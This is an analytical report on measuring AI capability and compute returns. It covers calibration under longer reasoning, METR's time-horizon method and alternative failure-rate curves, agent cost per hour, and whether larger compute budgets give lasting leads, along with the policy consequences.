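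In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), Mei, Zhang and colleagues ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort, and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy barely rose and calibration error grew. On questions that a model got wrong at every setting, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so the increase means the models became more confident in wrong answers.

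This pattern is plausible because extra compute helps less with facts the model never learned than with reasoning, as with side-by-side comparison of solutions. When the model doesn't know a fact, extra compute may only produce more arguments for a guess. Jurayj and colleagues' favourable result came from mathematics, so it may not carry over to factual questions.

Two other papers report harm from longer reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) studies budgets of up to about 2,000 tokens and defines the overconfidence gap at each budget as average confidence minus accuracy. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with larger budgets. The model had to judge how much confidence climate scientists had expressed in a statement, so the test measured agreement with experts,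 not whether the model's confidence in its own answers tracked their correctness.

Compute can also go into checking confidence instead of extending the answer. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws and estimate confidence again. This made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 better calibrated but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

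Even perfect calibration isn't enough to decide which questions to decline. A system that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every question is calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which ones to decline. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a selector to choose. On TriviaQA, it raised the answer rate from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On another dataset, Natural Questions, better confidence estimates alone didn't lift the penalised score above zero, the score for declining every question.

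Training can also make a system too cautious. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) tested several methods on 88 answerable questions and 158 unanswerable ones about invented things. The method that declined the unanswerable questions most often also lost much of its accuracy on the answerable ones. A system that always declined would respond correctly to 64% of this set, so the overall score depends heavily on the share of unanswerable questions.

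## Does converting success into task length settle the choice?

METR's time horizon expresses success as the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured as the time a skilled person needs. Most people find "twelve hours" easier to grasp than "log-odds of 1.4", and the measure has no ceiling. However, the conversion needs a curve that links success to task length, and different curves lead back to different scales. Calculations in this section without a named source are this report's own.

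### How METR computes the horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, which ranged from one second to 30 hours, and had each model attempt every task about eight times. Every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. Where a task had a continuous score, they set a pass mark at the level of human performance. They then fitted the curve

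ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t),

where p is the model's success probability, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers fitted to each model. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model in which the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of its human time.

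If the log-odds on a task of fixed length rise by Δ and β stays the same, ln h rises by Δ/β, so the horizon grows by a factor of e^(Δ/β). The factor is the same whether the horizon was one minute or ten hours, because on this model the logarithm of the horizon is log-odds in another unit.

In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and, only indirectly, an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. These values imply a β of about 0.6, so adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the horizon by about five. Doubling the horizon adds 0.42 to the log-odds, which raises success from 50% to 60% on one task, or from 90% to 93% on another.

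If two models have different slopes, their log-odds convert to hours at different rates. METR normally fits a separate slope, β, for each model, but when it tested a range of curves on tasks left out of the fit, a logistic curve with one shared slope predicted best. This gives some support for using the same conversion rate for all models.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains, however far it has already got. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. The 50% horizon is its half-life, ln 2/λ, and the horizon at any other success rate p is

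50% horizon × ln p / ln 0.5.

The 80%, 90% and 99% horizons are therefore 0.32, 0.15 and 0.014 of the 50% horizon, and each further nine divides the horizon by about ten. Such a curve would arise if a task consisted of many subtasks that all had to succeed, and if agents rarely recovered from mistakes. It also implies that an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

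This curve ties the horizon to nines instead of log-odds. Near certainty, the error rate on a task of length t is about λt, so making the horizon ten times longer adds one nine. On METR's curve with β = 0.6, the same increase adds only 0.6 nines, and a full nine requires a horizon 46 times longer. Converting success into hours therefore still involves choosing between log-odds and nines, through the choice of curve.

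The half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, doesn't fit the measurements well. For Opus 4.6 it predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, about three times METR's estimate. Kwa and colleagues had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where the model predicts a factor of three.

In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, e^(−(λt)^k). The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI models, significantly below 1 for every model, and at about 0.37 for people. The table shows the horizons each curve gives for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

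| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 10 min |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 37 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve, β = 0.6 | 1 h 11 min | 18 min | 20 seconds |

The last two rows of the table could easily switch order, because the result depends heavily on the fitted slopes. According to Ord, the Weibull curve in Hamilton's comparison gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve did, the opposite order from the table. The logistic curve fitted slightly better overall, but Ord slightly favoured the Weibull as more plausible in advance. He concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

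The failure rate can fall even if agents don't get more reliable as they work because, as Ord pointed out, some tasks may be harder per minute than others. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the average success rate across all tasks still falls more slowly than an exponential curve. The same happens with repeated attempts on tasks of mixed difficulty.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks also affect the fit. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. METR also tried capping the curve at 99.5%, because people, too, seem to fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. A curve with that cap never reaches 99.9%, so it has no 99.9% horizon.

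### Small gains per step, large gains in length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, count steps instead of minutes. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step. As in the earlier O-ring example, a chain of H steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)^H if mistakes are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. The longest chain that succeeds with probability q is therefore

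H = ln q / ln(1 − e) ≈ −ln q / e.

At q = 50%, the task length is about 7 steps for a per-step error rate of 10%, 69 for 1% and 693 for 0.1%. Raising step accuracy from 98% to 99% doubles the length, from 34 steps to 69, while raising it from 50% to 51% increases the length by 3%.

The formula also shows how progress can look slow in step accuracy but fast in task length. For the horizon to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the one before, although the length grows exponentially. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore give a false impression that progress is running out. The extra length is not necessarily valuable, since a user whose chains always have ten steps gains little from being able to run 693.

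They used a deliberately simple task to test how well the formula's assumptions hold. A model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn it got one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. It needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own, so any failure was in execution.

The first models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, task accuracy would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy per turn fell during the run, so the assumption of a constant error rate did not hold.

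The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, which they attribute to the length of the text. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, so past mistakes made new ones more likely. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, the length had little effect on accuracy, but the errors still lowered it. The errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, possibly because of their training or because the setup removed their reasoning from earlier turns.

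This could be consistent with Hamilton's result, in which the failure rate falls on longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues followed one kind of step through a single run, while METR's curve compares different tasks. The error rate could therefore rise within each run even if the average falls across a mixed set of tasks. Most of the agents in METR's recent tests are also reasoning models, which seem less prone to this rise within a run.

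The last experiment measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, none of the models tested could add more than six. The last column gives the step accuracy that the formula implies for the results of reasoning models from 2025.

| Model | Longest sum at 80% accuracy | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 99.990% |
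| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 steps | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 99.814% |

GPT-5 handled 18 times as many steps as Gemini, but their accuracy on a test of single steps would have differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Using compute for reasoning greatly increased the number of steps models could handle, while using it for majority voting gave only marginal gains in a preliminary test.

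Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks, where actions can differ in difficulty and more than one plan may be correct. Their score also gives no credit for correcting a mistake. For agents that can notice and undo errors, the formula underestimates the length of task they can complete.

### What more compute does to the horizon

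Because METR's curve is logistic, we can calculate how much success must improve for the horizon to grow in proportion to compute. With β = 0.6, a horizon ten times longer corresponds to an increase of 1.38 in log-odds on a task of fixed length. A tenfold increase in compute would therefore have to raise success from 50% to 80% on the same task. If it raises success by less than that, the compute used per hour of human work in the horizon goes up.

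In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, a December 2025 post, Ord estimated this cost from a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results. The chart plots the time horizons of several models against the money spent per task, with both axes logarithmic. Ord divided the cost of attempting a task at the 50% horizon by the length of that horizon to get an hourly rate, which he could compare with a software engineer's $120 an hour.

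Each model has a "sweet spot" where this rate is lowest. Up to that point, the horizon grows faster than spending, and beyond it more slowly. Ord puts the start of the plateau where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 (o3). Towards the plateau the rates rise steeply:

- Grok 4 goes from $0.40 an hour to $13.
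- GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.
- o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

For GPT-5, this means about $10 per attempt at 45 minutes and $240 at two hours. Spending rises 25-fold and the horizon 2.7-fold, so the horizon doubles about once for each tenfold increase in compute. If β is between 0.6 and 0.9 and doesn't change with compute, each tenfold increase adds 0.4 to 0.6 to the log-odds, enough to raise success from 50% to between 60% and 65%. That would be a respectable slope on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, but the hourly rate rises ninefold. Half the attempts fail at the 50% horizon, so a user who can check the results for free pays twice the hourly rate per success.

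Ord concludes that part of the growth in time horizons comes from unsustainable spending, and that practical use will fall further behind the trend. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models seem to be estimates, which may be several times too high. A uniform error in prices would change the hourly rates but not how spending scales with horizon.

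*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a reply from the AI safety group Redwood Research, says a system may spend more because its tasks are longer or because it spends more for each unit of human work. People also cost eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, so an agent whose cost rises from $5 to $40 between those tasks is no less competitive. Spending $40 on the one-hour task does make it less competitive, and that kind of increase has to stop when the agent becomes as expensive as a person.

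GPT-5's 25-fold increase in spending includes both kinds, with a factor of 2.7 for the longer task and a factor of 9 for extra spending per hour of human work. Redwood Research accepts that each model's returns eventually level off, so the disagreement is mainly about successive models. Redwood suspects that progress in 2025 came mostly from models that could do longer tasks at the same low fraction of human cost, with the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception. The charts in its post use invented data, so the post clarifies what to measure but doesn't settle the question.

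Ord answered that the early part of the curve can be steeper than proportional. He estimated by eye that for some models the horizon grows as roughly the fifth power of spending. That would strengthen the case for treating the early part separately, but some of the steepness may come from how the chart was made. Ord notes that some models give no answer until the last moment, which makes them look useless at small budgets. METR also warns that cutting off a long run early isn't the same as running an agent that knows it has a small budget. With agents set up for small budgets, the early part might be closer to proportional.

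Ord also offers evidence about spending per unit of human work. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model that he assumed it was trained from. He attributed 63% to 92% of the improvement on three mathematics and science benchmarks to longer outputs. Both models did the same tasks, so Redwood Research's distinction doesn't account for the extra tokens. But the post dates from October 2025 and covers only one pair of models on short questions, so it provides little evidence about agents that now work for hours.

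### How well METR can measure long tasks

METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 of its task set in January, with 228 tasks. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those, and the other 26 have estimated times. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

The task times are noisy. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One tentative correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises 80% horizons by up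 to 100%.

A few tasks can also change the horizon a lot. Leaving out tasks with public materials cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did very well on a handful of public research tasks. METR found no evidence of cheating, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, makes a similar complaint about 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. It also suggests that the horizon may add little to ordinary benchmark accuracy. This is nearly true by construction if the tasks and the slope are fixed, because a higher pass rate then means a longer horizon.

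These uncertainties matter when measuring returns to compute. If a tenfold increase in compute only doubles the horizon, the gain is about as large as the distance from METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 to either end of its interval. Comparing two budgets on the same tasks removes some of the shared error, but not the error from the choice of curve.

### Comparing people and agents at equal spending

The time horizon doesn't specify the agent's budget, and it discards information when a task has a continuous score. METR (2026) addressed both problems in July with the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which a person and an agent with the same budget make equal progress. Below that amount the agent makes more progress, and above it the person does. A finite expenditure horizon exists only if the agent's returns diminish faster than the person's, so an agent that beats people at every budget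 doesn't have one.

METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. Volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates to calculate that a further 1% speedup would take about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of their experiments, to improve on a record from March 2026.

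Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent progress disappeared when METR measured their solutions again. The contest's maintainer thought roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be good enough to accept.

The newer models' speedups grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, while METR assumed that human progress is proportional to it. A logarithmic curve always falls behind a straight line eventually. The budget at which it does so depends heavily on the line:

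| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed human cost tenfold raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and changes which model is ahead. METR says the ranking is roughly preserved and considers the measure useful as a common yardstick. The top row shows why the human estimate needs as much care as the agent's curve. METR also warns that the crossing point is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes.

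The expenditure horizon works without a success rate because the speedrun has a continuous score. Using it on a pass-or-fail task would require measuring how a person's chance of success rises with spending, which METR's timings of successful attempts don't show.

### The success rate still has to be chosen

A horizon in hours lets people compare an agent with work they know, provided they know whose hours were measured. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. The models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. A twelve-hour horizon may therefore correspond to an hour or two of work for staff who know the code well.

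Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the chosen success rate. Suppose one has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, and the other has a 50% horizon of 6 hours and a β of 1. At 80%, the first model's horizon falls to 1.2 hours and the second's to 1.5, so the second ranks higher. Something similar may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5, which Ord describes as excellent at 50% and only average at 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* plots horizons at both rates, so readers can see such differences.

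METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest to estimate, but users need a rate that fits their costs. In the earlier $100 example, dropping human review paid off above a success rate of about 95.6%. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would meet that standard on tasks of up to 47 minutes if the failure rate were constant, but only up to four minutes on METR's logistic curve with β = 0.6. Kwa and colleagues wrote that they had too little data to measure horizons confidently at success rates as high as 95%.

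## Does a bigger compute budget give a lasting lead?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) examines whether a developer whose compute budget grows slowly can catch up with one whose budget grows quickly. In its model, a frontier developer raises its spending on training 3.6-fold every year, while a small developer always spends $1,000. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms help both, so even the fixed budget buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute each year as the year before. The gap in training loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, first widens and then closes.

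In July 2026 the same three researchers and two colleagues at MIT FutureTech (Fogelson et al.) proved that this result depends on the score. The gap closes on some scores and stays open on others, even for the same systems. Figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.

### The same two budgets on three scales

Suppose two developers start with equal compute budgets, and one budget grows tenfold a year while the other doubles. Suppose also that each developer's error rate is C^(−0.3), where C is its compute relative to the start.

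| Year | Success, larger budget | Success, smaller budget | Gap in points | Gap in nines | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | 18.8% | 31 | 0.21 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 74.9% | 34.0% | 41 | 0.42 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 87.4% | 46.4% | 41 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 96.8% | 64.6% | 32 | 1.05 | 2.82 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 87.5% | 12 | 2.10 | 4.96 |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 98.4% | 1.6 | 4.19 | 9.67 |

The gap in success probability peaks between years 2 and 3 and then shrinks towards zero, while the gap in nines grows by 0.21 every year. In year 20, a user with a single task would hardly notice which system had done it, but a firm with a million tasks would see about one failure with the larger budget and 15,600 with the smaller one.

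The delay between the two developers in reaching a given success rate doesn't depend on the scale used to score success. The developer with the larger budget reaches 90% after 3.3 years and the other after 11.1, a delay of nearly eight years. For 99%, the delay is twice as long.

### Which scores close the gap

Fogelson and colleagues consider any score P(C) that is a smooth function of compute and never falls as compute grows. They call it "meek" if

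P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every starting budget C₀ and every pair of yearly growth factors b > a > 1. On a meek score, the slower budget eventually catches up, however much faster the other one grows. They call all other such scores "mighty". The gap on a mighty score may grow forever, as it does in nines, or settle at a constant size.

A bigger compute budget gives no lasting lead on any score with an upper bound, such as success probability, a benchmark average or a win rate against a fixed opponent. Both developers move up the same curve towards the same limit, so the gap between their scores eventually shrinks towards zero.

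The gap between two budgets' scores on an unbounded measure closes over time (the measure is "meek") only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. If the budgets grow by factors of b and a each year, their logarithms after t years are roughly t × log b and t × log a. The difference between these logarithms keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference, so a score equal to log log C keeps a constant gap. For budgets that grow tenfold and twofold a year, that gap is 1.20.

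Such a score grows very slowly. It gains the same amount each time compute is squared, so going from 10^10 to 10^20 operations raises it as much as going from 10^20 to 10^40. Few unbounded scores in use grow more slowly than this, so in practice the classification nearly always depends on whether the score has an upper limit.

The result for unbounded scores requires that the score's slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. Without this condition, a score could stay flat for long stretches and jump by one point at ever wider intervals. It would grow more slowly than log log C on average, but each jump would reopen a one-point gap until the slower budget reached the same jump.

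Fogelson and colleagues prove that a score is meek for budgets that grow as powers of time, such as t³ and t, exactly when it is meek for budgets that grow exponentially. But convergence can take far longer with power-law growth. With the error formula above, the gap in scores between the t³ and t budgets peaks at 38 points in about year 6 and doesn't fall to 12 points until year 1,000.

### When the growing budget pays for test-time compute

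The same reasoning applies to two developers with equally trained models and different token budgets. Suppose each makes repeated attempts, with a perfect checker, at tasks spread evenly in difficulty, so that coverage after k attempts is k/(k + 1). If both budgets start at one attempt, and one grows tenfold a year while the other doubles, the gap in coverage is 24 points after one year and 0.1 points after ten, but the gap in nines grows by about 0.7 a year. Fogelson and colleagues draw the same contrast from the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to repeated sampling.

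The number of nines can grow without bound here only because the checker is perfect and no task is impossible. Imperfect checkers and majority voting usually limit the number of nines. Both developers end up at that limit, so the gap closes in nines as well. For many practical uses of test-time compute, a larger token budget therefore gives no lasting lead on any of the three scales unless the developer also improves the model or the checker.

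An unbounded score can also level off in practice. Fogelson and colleagues cite *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained agents to play Hex, a two-player game in which each side tries to connect its edges of the board, and varied how many positions an agent searched before each move, from one to 512. As search increased, the agent's Elo rating followed an S-curve and flattened out. The Elo formula has no ceiling, but Jones used boards small enough for an existing program to play perfectly, and no amount of search could take an agent meaningfully above perfect play, which he set at zero Elo. The example is therefore weaker evidence about games, or jobs, in which perfect play is far out of reach.

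It can be impossible to tell from data whether a curve has a ceiling. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted two formulas to the same small language models, with N parameters, D training tokens and k attempts per question. One of them models the average of −log(pass@k) as

E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where E is a floor that neither training nor sampling can remove. If training stays fixed, extra attempts shrink only the last term, so coverage stays below 100% and the nines are bounded. The other formula assumes that success rates across questions follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Coverage then approaches 100% and nines grow without limit. When the researchers used the formulas to predict models outside the fitted range, the relative errors were 2.8% and 8.4%. Both are usable forecasts over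 the range tested, but they put the number of nines in opposite classes.

### What governments and companies would do differently

Fogelson and colleagues argue that the choice of score matters for policy because bounded and unbounded scores call for different responses. If people value a capability on an unbounded scale, a few companies or countries that can keep multiplying their budgets will control the best version of it and can set the terms on which others use it. If the valuable part of the capability is bounded, it spreads to many developers, and regulators have to deal with all of them.

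Restrictions on chip exports, for example, can keep a rival permanently behind on an unbounded score. They only delay the rival on a bounded score, provided that its effective compute keeps growing exponentially at some rate. A delay can still be useful. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which only a few organisations have powerful models and can develop safety procedures before everyone else catches up. They add that the same window lets small groups accumulate power.

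Some dangers depend mainly on whether a model crosses a threshold. Fogelson and colleagues mention the ability to reliably automate a phishing campaign or guide a novice through key steps of making a weapon. Once a model can do this, further improvement may add little harm, and developers with small budgets will eventually cross the same threshold. Other quantities, such as the number of targets an attacker can reach, have no obvious limit. The outcome also depends on how quickly defenders improve, which the classification doesn't cover.

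When a threshold matters, the delay is more useful than either gap. If a capability becomes dangerous at 90% success, a regulator needs to know when small developers will reach that level. In the worked example, they reach it in year 11, whichever scale is used to measure success.

### How long is the long run?

A closing gap may first widen for years. For the error formula C^(−α), the gap in success probability peaks after

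ln(ln b / ln a) / (α × (ln b − ln a)) years.

The height of the peak depends only on ln b / ln a, and α determines when it comes. In the worked example, the peak is 42 points and comes after two and a half years. If α were 0.03 instead of 0.3, the peak would be just as high but would come after 25 years.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the near term with METR's time horizon. They start both developers at GPT-4 in March 2023 and assume that the frontier developer's horizon doubles every seven months, while the developer with the smaller budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Calculated from their constants, the gap in success on four-hour tasks peaks at about 47 points in early 2028 and nearly disappears by 2040, while the gap in horizon keeps growing. They call these curves stylised and not forecasts. METR's January 2026 update found much faster progress from 2024 on, so the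 seven-month doubling time is out of date and the peak would come earlier.

The gap lasts longer on longer tasks. For a job of ten steps that must all succeed, the gap in the worked example peaks at 85 points in year 7 and is still 73 points in year 10, when the gap on a single step has fallen to 12. Although the score is bounded, a user with such jobs would see a large lead for more than a decade.

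Recent evidence doesn't clearly show either pattern. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Chinese and open models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant lag, whereas the lag in the worked example grows by about eight months every year. A constant lag suggests that effective compute has grown at similar rates on both sides, and Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the compute gap hasn't changed much. In the worked example, a fixed tenfold ratio would produce a constant gap of 0.3 nines.

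Epoch AI expects the gap between the US and China to narrow little over the next two to three years. It thinks developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't catch up fully by being more efficient. Their best method is to train on the outputs of stronger models, which Epoch guesses could shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several. A frontier company can prevent this by keeping its best models private.

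The budgets may also stop diverging. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that frontier spending can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows with it. Gundlach and colleagues found that if investment stopped growing after five years, the gap in loss would hardly change. The worked example gives a similar result for success probability. If the larger budget slows to twofold growth after year 5, the gap in year 10 is 11 percentage points instead of 12, but the gap in nines stays at 1.05 instead of reaching 2.10.

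Even when measured in nines, the gap between the developers stops growing if the error rate can't fall below some floor. Suppose one task in a thousand is impossible for both developers. The gap then peaks at 1.8 nines in about year 11 and falls to 1.2 by year 20 and 0.5 by year 30. Fogelson and colleagues derive their growing gap in nines by assuming that this floor is negligible, which can't be true on a benchmark with errors in its answer key.

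Some rewards depend only on rank, such as a contract that goes to the best system. A lead of 0.01 points then counts as much as a lead of 40, so the developer with more compute keeps winning even on a score where the gap closes. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such cases because the reward depends on both developers' compute and not on one curve. Rewards in head-to-head contests come close to depending only on rank. Jones found that Elo rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, the budgets growing tenfold and twofold a year would be about 700 points apart after two years, and the system with the larger budget would win 98% of games. This advantage would last until both systems approached perfect play.

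### Trading training compute for test-time compute

A developer with too little training compute can use more compute at test time instead. How far this makes up for the shortage depends on how much test-time compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute, and on where this substitution stops working.

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) studied several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Jones had already measured this tradeoff in Hex, where a tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in search. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* summarises both and estimates that ten times the test-time compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute.

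In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) repeated the estimate with public results for language models. He wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Such a ban would be less effective if a model below the limit could match larger ones by reasoning for longer.

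To score 70% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while the best trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his token counts give a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders, close to Jones's figure for Hex. The factor in computation is probably smaller. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, following the standard scaling rule, each token from the larger model takes about three times as much computation, and the factor falls from 14 to about 4.5.

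The exchange rate between training compute and test-time compute varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, which took about a ninth as much compute to train. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens. On a version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla estimated each gain from only two effort settings.

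He also found that in every release period, scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and that models trained with more compute scored higher at any token budget. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise says the exchange works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. These findings support the case for training limits, but the data are sparse, and most training-compute figures for closed models are estimates. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling with filtering, the method most likely to keep adding nines when a good checker exists.

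Roberts and colleagues studied that method and found that the best way to train a model depends on how many attempts it will get. They compared models with 5 million to 901 million parameters at equal training budgets and equal test-time budgets, so smaller models got more attempts. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, a 37-million-parameter model trained on unusually many tokens reached 49.9% coverage. The best model trained by the standard rule had 455 million parameters and reached 27.3%. The test-time budget allowed about 27 attempts by the small model and two by the large one. The smaller models scored higher on all eight tasks, though several scores were below 2% and all of them measure coverage, not delivered answers. Nobody has yet shown that the result holds for models as large as those sold commercially.

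Test-time compute can also feed back into training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences for governance depend on whether developers use it to serve users or to train models within the lab. In the second case, a model reasons at length to produce good solutions, and a successor of similar size learns to give them directly. The limits that Ruiloba Portilla measured apply to one model at a time, so they wouldn't necessarily limit a series of models trained this way. He finds that the conditions for such training are in place, because models are getting smaller for their training compute and good reasoning is getting cheaper to generate. By his median estimate, the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' index falls 73-fold a year, though weighted averages of the same data range from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, depending on whether he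 includes one outlying threshold. Public data don't show whether any lab is training models this way.
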